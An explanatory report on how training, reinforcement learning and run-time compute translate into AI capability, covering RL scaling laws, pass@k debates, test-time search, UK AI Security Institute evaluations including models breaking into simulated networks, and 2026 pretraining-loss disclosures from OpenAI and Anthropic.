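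Each tenfold increase in compute added 220 to 240 Elo points, enough for the stronger network to win about four out of five contests. A line fitted to runs of up to 10^17 FLOP predicted the rating at 10^19 FLOP to within about 80 points, or 11 percentage points in the chance of winning. The forecast was useful but somewhat too optimistic.

Craftax also produced an exception, where a smaller network overtook a larger one over part of the range as compute increased. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the networks forgot how to fight while learning to enter a dungeon, which earns more reward. Swapping one skill for another needs no extra capacity, and the smaller network could train on more of the game with the same compute. They conclude that a single law may not cover every task. This is a reason to be cautious about applying curves from mathematics problems to agents that work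 on long software projects.

### Ord's exchange rate

A developer could also use the same compute to let the finished model think for longer. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that this is far more efficient, because matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

The figure comes from the two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show accuracy on AIME against the logarithm of compute over a hundredfold increase. With longer thinking, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. With more reinforcement learning, it rises from about 33% to 66%, or 16 to 17 points for each tenfold increase. Ord treats the second slope as half the first, so matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.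 In general, matching the gain from x times as much inference compute takes x² times as much reinforcement learning compute.

OpenAI's chart for o3 gives a similar slope, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute across the training of o1 and o3. Taken literally, the readings imply that a 60-point gain requires about 4,300 times more compute on the o1 chart and 7,400 times more on the o3 chart, so 10,000 times is a rough, rounded figure for that gain.

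Ord also compares how many tokens models need to reach the same scores. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts (the square root of 10 is 3.2). GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3. That fits the rule if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has not disclosed the figure, so this second comparison is weak evidence.

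Reinforcement learning plausibly adds little capability per unit of compute because it gives the model so little feedback. Pretraining provides feedback on every token, while a rollout of 10,000 tokens may show only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining does.

Ord calculates that a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning, based on older estimates that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference. Ord thinks companies had already increased reinforcement learning by about that factor while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they started from almost nothing. They can't repeat that increase at such a low cost. The first version of Ord's essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, from October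 2025, allowed for one more cheap jump from a further tenfold increase. A month later, Ord wrote of "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more.

If this is right, a developer with few chips loses less than it might seem by falling behind on reinforcement learning, because its rivals gain little capability from the extra compute they use. The shortage would instead hurt it when it runs its models.

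Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026 that the data are too limited for strong conclusions, because OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the original o1 charts and the slopes depend on few points. Ord's later version of the essay reproduces a labelled copy of the charts that confirms the hundredfold range, which answers part of the complaint. The data still cover only one company's training method and one mathematics contest. Ord responds that other companies' models are about as good as OpenAI's, so none of them can be getting much better returns, but this evidence is indirect at best.

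Epoch AI suspects that reinforcement learning has become more efficient since o1, and even a modest improvement would also change Ord's result a great deal. The gap between 100 and 10,000 times more compute comes entirely from a factor of two in slope. If a better recipe doubled the slope for reinforcement learning, 100 times more compute would produce the same gain in reinforcement learning as in inference. Epoch AI points out that ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as that of DeepSeek's method on comparable tests, though at far smaller scales than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget.

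In the worked example above, where the steepness is 1.70, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only about five times as much compute. That is a gain of 24 points, while Ord's line would give about 11 for the same increase in compute. But the small model was trained on problems much like those in the test, and close to its ceiling it gains almost nothing, while Ord's line keeps rising. No single exchange rate between compute and score can hold along an entire S-curve, and Ord says that the straight lines in OpenAI's charts are presumably the middle of such a curve.

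Epoch AI agrees that extra inference is often cheaper than more reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already do with enough inference. It adds that reinforcement learning also makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference, such as many of the long software tasks from the evaluation group METR. Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities in this way is itself disputed.

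### New abilities or old ones?

The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A base model that solves each problem in a set 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. If reinforcement learning turns it into a model that always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@1 rises to 70% but its pass@256 falls to 70%, so the base model solves more problems when both are given enough attempts.

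According to Shen and colleagues' summary, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models matched or beat their trained versions when k was large. On this view, reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at finding solutions already within its reach. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites six further studies that support this view, and others that found that base models could check and backtrack before any reinforcement learning.

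On the other side, Shen and colleagues cite Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning combines skills from pretraining into new ones. Sun and colleagues saw sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, an experiment that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 chip-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. The trained model found solution strategies beyond the base model's and rivalled larger models on some tests. Short training runs may therefore understate what reinforcement learning can do.

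*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that training has given a model new abilities if it solves problems that the base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts. Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test on problems that their model had failed in all 128 attempts. More attempts per problem during training increased the share of these problems that the model could solve at least once in four tries, although its average score fell. This is evidence of new abilities, but it is not decisive, because a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average still has about an even chance of failing 128 times in a row.

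Shen and colleagues used chess to look more closely, because a program can check every move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also reinforced some wrong moves. Except in the smallest models, reinforcement learning hardly changed pass@16, and spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised it further.

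The two sides come closest to agreeing about abilities that are almost absent from the base model. A solution that appears once in a thousand attempts is within the base model's reach by the pass@k test, but it is of little use to someone who can't check a thousand answers. Producing it reliably is, for most practical purposes, a new ability. The experiments don't show reinforcement learning producing, with a reasonable amount of compute, an ability for which the base model had no starting point. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned from self-play with no human examples, but a language model that starts from random parameters would almost never write anything that earns a reward.

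This limits how much a weak base model can improve. Suppose a strong base model solves a type of problem 5% of the time and a weak one 0.1% of the time. With 16 attempts per problem, the strong model has a 56% chance of at least one success to learn from, and the weak one has 1.6%. With 512 attempts, the weak model's chance rises to 40%, but this takes 32 times as many rollouts. More inference compute can therefore partly make up for weaker pretraining, but Cheng and colleagues found that on hard problems 512 attempts gave worse final results than a smaller number.

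Shen and colleagues found that a chess model's pretraining loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the moves of human games, predicted well how it would score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models with more pretraining also improved faster. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. The versions trained on more tokens started reinforcement learning ahead, and their lead grew.

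## How much capability does more compute at run time buy?

A trained model often does much better on a hard task when it gets more compute at run time, but each further gain tends to take several times as much compute as the one before. The gains are largest where the model can test its ideas or someone can easily tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### Ways to spend more compute on a task

The simplest way to use more compute at run time is to let the model reason for longer, or to let an agent run more commands and read the results before deciding what to do next. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so longer reasoning also takes more time.

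The model can instead attempt the same task many times, all at once if there are enough chips. The system then has to choose among the answers. It can take a majority vote, as OpenAI did with o1, and pick the most common answer. It can also use a checker, such as a program that tests the model's code or a second model trained to score answers.

Search uses the checker before an answer is finished. The model writes several possible next steps, a scoring model rates them, and the model continues only from the most promising. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, built such a scoring model without human labels. They had a language model finish the problem many times from each step of a solution, then used the results to estimate how likely that step was to lead to a correct answer. Counting only finished answers understates the compute that search uses,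 because the chips also score partial answers and generate branches that the search abandons. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the compute used to generate text separately from the compute used to score it.

Developers also run several copies of a model as a team that exchanges messages. In a debate, the copies read one another's answers and revise their own. In a mixture of agents, one copy combines the others' answers. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compares both methods with majority voting and with a single model revising its own work, and concludes that the teams use compute more efficiently.

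### Recognising a right answer

If a model solves a certain problem in 5% of its attempts, the chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance of at least one success is 64%. With a reliable checker to identify a correct answer, using 20 times the compute therefore raises the success rate from 5% to 64%. Without a checker, picking one of the 20 answers at random still gives a success rate of 5%, because on average only one of them is right.

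A majority vote would probably do even worse here, because any mistake the model makes more than 5% of the time will tend to win. Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, a vote over 21 attempts is right about 83% of the time.

An imperfect checker also limits how much repeated attempts can improve accuracy. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in 20. If about 50 out of 1,000 attempts at the first problem are right, the checker accepts those 50 along with about 48 wrong ones. Only 51% of the accepted answers are right, and making more attempts doesn't raise that percentage.

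Repeated attempts therefore help most with computer programs, formal proofs and other work that a machine can test. Reinforcement learning also works best on these tasks, for the same reason.

The 64% also assumes that every problem is equally hard. If the model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in half of a set and never solves the rest, its average success rate is still 5%, but 20 attempts at each problem solve only 44% of the set. Because the average alone overstates what more attempts will achieve, *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) models the whole spread of success rates.

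### Trading training for inference

Well before reasoning models existed, Jones (2021) measured how far run-time compute can replace training compute in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. He trained about 200 small networks to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. He used AlphaZero's method, which searches through possible continuations before each move. By varying the size of this search, he found that ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times more compute during play, at the same playing strength.

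Jones was surprised that training compute and compute during play were so easy to exchange, since he had thought compute during play was much less valuable. He reasoned that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

The trade saves money only if people use the model relatively little. At Jones's rate, a developer that cuts training tenfold saves 90% of the training cost, but every use then costs 15 times as much. The developer saves money overall only if lifetime inference would originally have cost less than about 6% of the training cost (0.9 divided by 14).

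For language models, Ord told 80,000 Hours that roughly ten times as much inference compute can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute, which raises the threshold to 10% of training compute. The 100-billion-parameter model from the first section would pass that threshold after 60 days of answering 100 million questions a day with short answers. Cutting training compute would therefore increase total compute for a popular product, but it makes much more sense for someone who needs only a few answers.

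In the best-known early test on language models, Snell and colleagues used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. Then they compared the model, given extra compute at run time, with one about 14 times larger that answered each problem once.

For a fair comparison, both models get the same total compute for pretraining and inference. Pretraining takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and inference takes about 2. If both models pretrain on X tokens and the large one generates Y tokens over its life, the small one can therefore generate 14 + 39X/Y times as many. That is about 400 times as many when Y is a tenth of X, and about 18 times as many when Y is ten times X.

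The small model usually did better on the easier problems. On the hardest ones, extra attempts and revisions helped very little, and the larger model did better. Heavy use also favoured the larger model on hard problems, because the small model then had less compute for each question.

The best method depended on difficulty too. Revising one answer worked well on easy problems, where the first attempt was usually on the right track, while fresh attempts or a search worked better on hard problems. By choosing the method to suit the problem, Snell and colleagues used about a quarter of the compute to do as well as the usual approach of picking the best of many attempts. That figure excludes the 2,048 attempts they made at each problem to measure its difficulty.

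Both results are now dated. Snell and colleagues had to train their model specially to revise its answers because even the strongest models of the time were bad at it, whereas reasoning models learn to do this through reinforcement learning. Roberts and colleagues have since asked how a developer should use a fixed pretraining budget if it knows it will sample many answers. They fitted their formulas to 106 small models and gave each the same inference budget, about the compute a 70-billion-parameter model uses to produce one token, which allows a one-billion-parameter model 70 attempts.

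The best choice was a much smaller model, trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Roberts and colleagues confirmed this by pretraining several such models, and the advantage remained after fine-tuning. But all their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. The researchers also counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, so the result is most useful to developers with a reliable checker.

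### What current models gain

The broadest recent measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports tests of six models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between May 2025 and March 2026. The token limit for each run was between 5 and 30 million, counting everything the model read and wrote. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit any number of answers.

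The table gives the average gain in percentage points. The last column compares one long run with ten runs that share the same total budget, and counts a task as solved if any of the ten succeeds.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
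| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

The gain from more compute varied widely across tests and models. Gains on the two software tests were small partly because their usual budgets are already large. HealthBench scores barely rose with over 600 times as many tokens in one run, but they rose more than scores on any other test with fresh starts. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. On a separate set of 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

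The experiment also measured how much feedback from a checker helps. In half of the runs, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Even the 9-point gain reflects lenient scoring, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for any correct submission, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong answer. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most tests.

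A larger token budget does not help a model that keeps submitting essentially the same answer. Most failed runs on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro ended for this reason, with tokens left unused. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar limit in 19 open models that answered each question once. On school-level mathematics, their accuracy flattened out below 10^16 FLOP per question, which is 50,000 tokens from a 100-billion-parameter model. On harder tests, accuracy flattened out at higher compute, but extra compute still did not help a model solve problems beyond its ability.

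Newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, three of the six models, all among the most recent, did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Developers who want the most from such models will tend to run them for longer, and adding more copies doesn't make a long run finish sooner.

### More tokens or better tokens?

AI companies usually plot accuracy against compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by ten. Ord points out in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that a straight line on such a chart means compute must rise exponentially for accuracy to improve steadily, although it looks as if both rise at a steady rate.

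One of his examples is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early reasoning model, which gained 28 points on the hardest problems of a mathematics test by using 30 times as many tokens. Along that line, the first ten points take 3.4 times as many tokens and the first 20 take 11 times as many. On a linear axis, the same line would rise steeply and then flatten, and the last eight points would take up most of the chart's width.

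The logarithmic axis is a reasonable choice, since a linear one would crowd the low-compute results together at the left edge, but it makes extreme compute use look moderate. Ord gives the example of the preview version of o3, which wrote about as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve one puzzle that his ten-year-old child could solve in a couple of minutes.

Ord used Epoch AI's data on Sonnet 3.7 to separate the improvement that reinforcement learning brings through better answers at the same length from the improvement that comes from the longer reasoning it makes possible. To measure the first, he compared the score of an earlier model, the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, with the score Sonnet 3.7 would get using the same number of tokens. The remaining gain came from letting Sonnet 3.7 write more.

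| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from more tokens (points) | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice contest) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier estimated the split at about half and half. They credited reinforcement learning with the whole difference between the base model and Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning switched off. But even then, Sonnet 3.7's answers were about twice as long as the base model's. Ho and Berg mentioned this as a source of uncertainty, and Ord corrects for it by comparing the models at equal length.

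Ord's numbers have weaknesses. They cover one pair of models from one company, and Anthropic has not confirmed that the older model was the base for Sonnet 3.7. If Sonnet 3.7 started from a better model, the part of the gain due to reinforcement learning would be even smaller. The straight lines also can't continue all the way to 0% or 100%. Ord tried S-shaped curves on the practice contest, where this matters most, and more tokens still accounted for most of the gain.

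A deeper difficulty is how to divide credit for the gain between training and inference. Reinforcement learning taught Sonnet 3.7 to use the extra length, so the base model could not have gained the 28 points just by writing 30 times as much. One could fairly credit training with the entire gain. The split is more useful for understanding costs, because most of the improvement requires paying for the additional tokens each time. This is compatible with Epoch AI's argument from the previous section that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference.

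Ord left open whether later generations of reasoning models would follow the same pattern. McFadyen and colleagues partly answered this by giving old and new models the same budgets. The newer models solved more tasks, and more reliably, especially the hard ones, so progress since 2025 has not come only from using more tokens. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the newer models may also have had better pretraining.

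### What two results cost in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way to prove that a message or website is genuine). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break.

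Mythos Preview worked as a team of agents with mathematical software and access to published research. One agent dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible. Another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The researcher who ran the project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The researcher mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas.

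For about the same price, Mythos Preview also improved by a factor of 200 to 800 on the best attack of its type against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. This took about a week and a billion output tokens. If the model had 100 billion active parameters (Anthropic gives no figure), generating those tokens would have taken 2 × 10^20 FLOP, one thirty-thousandth of the pretraining compute in the first section's example. This estimate excludes the compute used to process what the agents read, but the gap is so wide that the omission hardly matters.

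The HAWK attack was much easier to check than the AES attack. It exists as working code, and *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, reports that it runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK that the designers had provided as a challenge. The blogger writes that the attack extends well-known tools and uses no fundamentally new mathematics, and considers such problems especially suitable for AI for that reason. Nobody can run the AES attack, because it would need 2^105 encrypted messages. Two researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct, about four times as long as the model took to find it.

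It is easier to tell whether a break-in has succeeded than whether a new attack on a cipher works. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. If 30% is the true rate, at least one of five attempts would succeed 83% of the time, and the attacker would know which one had worked.

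The AI Security Institute then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the time and cost of a typical run.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
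|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. Breaking into a real company with a security team watching could cost considerably more or fail.

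### Paying once and paying every time

Attacking a thousand such networks would cost $168,000 at the median price, because each one needs a new run. By contrast, Anthropic paid for the HAWK attack once, and anyone can now use the published method without repeating the search. Every new task needs run-time compute, but some tasks need doing only once. This is the first section's distinction between reaching a capability once and using it at scale.

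Later models often achieve the same result at lower cost. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy for 61% less than its predecessor and in little more than a third of the time. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer output tokens per solved task on four of six tests, but found no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Ord expects the cost of a given ability to keep falling, so an ability that is too expensive for ordinary use when it first appears becomes common some years later. If he is right, developers and users who spend very large sums on inference are mostly paying to get abilities earlier.

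More compute at run time may not always be enough to complete a task. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, although the institute says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The next models succeeded for a few hundred dollars.

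## Does frontier capability still depend on large training runs?

Frontier capability depends less on the size of a single training run than it did in 2023, though the evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have made large gains with little or no improvement in pretraining, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than outsiders had assumed. But OpenAI's base models have begun to improve quickly again, and the most capable Claude models may well be those trained with the most compute.

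Until November 2026 outsiders had little evidence on this question, because the leading companies kept the quality of their base models secret. Then OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's. Both were writing about how companies could agree to slow AI development, but their figures also help show how much a large training run contributes to capability.

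### Large gains without better pretraining

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that one calculates it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over the text. GPT-4o's loss on OpenAI's test text is 0.904, the same as that of a model that gave every correct token a probability of about 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761, which corresponds to about 47%.

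Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, because it describes the raw base model. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The Chinese technology outlet Synced (机器之心) lists the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

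| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(The two companies measure loss on different text, so only losses from the same company are comparable. "Claude 3.6" is the informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

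OpenAI's models gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while their loss barely changed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of this gain to reinforcement learning. The losses also fit two earlier guesses, that o1 and o3 share GPT-4o's base model and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was developed from Claude 3.5. They don't prove either guess, since two different base models can have the same loss.

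OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a large pretrained model without o1's reasoning training, in February 2025. Its loss was clearly lower than o3's, but it scored 12 points lower. Kaplan uses this comparison to argue against limiting AI development by loss alone. For example, a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

The disappointment with GPT-4.5 confirmed existing doubts about scaling up pretraining. In late 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had said that "pretraining as we know it will unquestionably end". Around the same time, the newsletter Understanding AI noted that OpenAI was charging $200 a month for its best version of o1 but had not released its large model Orion at any price, which suggested that Orion wasn't much better than what customers already had. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he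 believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. Each GPT generation had been about a hundred times larger than the last, but GPT-5, released in summer 2025, broke that pattern. Continuing it would have required about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, or more than 300,000 H100s for three months.

Still, GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so the lower loss probably helped. The comparison with o3 is also uneven, because o3 reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4.5 does not, so part of o3's lead comes from extra inference compute. OpenAI has not shown what GPT-4.5's base model would have scored after as much reinforcement learning as o3 had. The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest that it would have ended up ahead, because their models with lower loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning.

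### What the step to reasoning was worth

More than a year before the companies published their losses, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating test scores to training compute for earlier GPT models, whose compute they could estimate. They then used the curve to find the compute that corresponded to o1's score, and divided it by the compute used for GPT-4o. For example, if a tenfold increase in pretraining raises the score by 25 points and the reasoning model scores 24 points higher than the original model, reasoning gives the same gain as multiplying pretraining compute by 10^(24/25), or about nine.

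Ho and Berg estimated a ninefold gain for o1, at its highest reasoning setting, on a test of graduate-level science questions. Across three tests and several pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, their estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central figure of about 10. The reasoning models had probably taken less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from. Ho and Berg think the improvement was plausibly larger than that from the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, at least on these tests.

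The range is wide because Ho and Berg had few models to fit the curve to. Some of the test questions may also have been in the training text, and o3 may have started from the newer GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Ho and Berg ignored other pretraining improvements from the same years, which may have made the estimate too low. The tenfold gain also includes the effect of longer answers.

The gain was also uneven. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a large reasoning budget, the gain was four times as large on a practice mathematics contest as on the science questions. Reasoning models did better on most of the tests in Epoch AI's collection, but no better on about a tenth of them. They were barely better at guessing where someone had taken a photograph or at writing fiction. A developer that wants these abilities can't count on reasoning training to replace a larger pretraining run.

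A larger pretraining run was not always an option either. Ho and Berg note that there isn't enough text for a run many orders of magnitude beyond the largest ones, so when the curve gives a very high figure, a run of that size could not take place. In such cases, reasoning allowed performance that more chips alone would not have reached.

### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

On the day of Kaplan's essay, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that people usually overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less.

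The number covers all of training, including reinforcement learning and everything else after pretraining. McCandlish confirmed this in a follow-up post, according to LessWrong user backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. If reinforcement learning took a substantial share of that total, as it did for xAI's Grok 4, pretraining these models took even less.

At the rate used in the first section, a 10^26 FLOP training run takes about 32,000 H100s for three months, and a 3 × 10^25 FLOP run takes fewer than 10,000 for the same period. Either would still be a large cluster for a developer like DeepSeek, which pretrained V3 on about 2,000 chips and V4 with about 10^25 FLOP. But leading American companies now have clusters several times larger than 32,000 H100s, and Anthropic evidently did not need a cluster that large for most of its models.

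McCandlish's "most" allows for exceptions, and these may be the models that matter most to this question. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum about the economics of large models, pointed out that the statement would still be true if Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, had exceeded the threshold. He thinks they did, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He places Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5, below it. These are guesses based on prices and hardware, and Nesov had to revise them after the disclosure. He had estimated the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and now thinks it took about half as many chips as he had assumed.

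Part of the confusion comes from counting operations without specifying their precision. A chip can do at least twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so 10^26 operations can take quite different amounts of chip time. As far as Nesov could tell, McCandlish did not specify which precision he meant.

A single run's total can also leave out compute that contributed to the model's ability. Nesov suspects that Anthropic improved Opus 4.8 partly by training it on the output of the larger Mythos 5. If so, some of Opus 4.8's ability came from a larger training run that its own total may not include. A developer with the same number of chips but no model like Mythos could not use the same method unless it trained on the output of another developer's model.

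Anthropic had made a similar disclosure in early 2025, when, according to a note on Willison's blog, it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Later models may well have been much bigger, but most of those released in 2026 were still below 10^26 FLOP.

Kaplan argues that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capability in recent years, so total training compute is now a worse guide to a model's strength than loss is. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer that put no limits on its own research might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use that figure to define frontier models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

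backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Nesov was less alarmed, because better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given model by a limited factor. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the improvements made since then are worth a factor of three. A newcomer with all those improvements would still need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5, and more to match Fable 5.2. The newcomer would also need to know the improvements, which Anthropic does not publish.

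### OpenAI's loss starts falling again

OpenAI's record covers 13 released models since GPT-3.5 and a newer internal one. The loss hardly changed for most of that period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The loss dropped quickly from GPT-5.3 onward, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for the internal model.

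Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) measured the change in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR. They fitted two straight lines, joined at a break point, to loss by release date, leaving out the internal model and estimating the date of the break from the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months of progress at the new rate would have taken more than five years at the old one.

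The exact ratio depends on the method. With other ways of fitting the trend, METR's range is about four to ten times, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. The second line also rests on less than a year of data. But even a fourfold acceleration is surprising, because standard scaling laws predict that loss should fall more and more slowly. These laws usually have the form

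loss = E + A / C^α

where C is training compute, E is a floor that remains because some text is unpredictable, and A and α are constants that come from fitting the curve to data. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of whatever loss remains above the floor. If that remainder is 0.50 and each tenfold increase removes 30% of it (both invented figures), the next three increases lower the loss by 0.15, 0.105 and 0.074. A developer that increases compute tenfold at regular intervals therefore gets a little less each time.

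The formula produces a slope seven times as steep only if compute growth, counted in factors of ten per year, becomes at least seven times as fast. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have had to grow more than 16,000-fold a year after the break, which is impossible. If it had been growing by only 30% a year, a little over sixfold a year would be enough. Better algorithms and data also count as growth, because they make each FLOP more effective. So either OpenAI's pretraining made unusually little progress before 2026, or something other than compute improved a great deal in 2026, or both.

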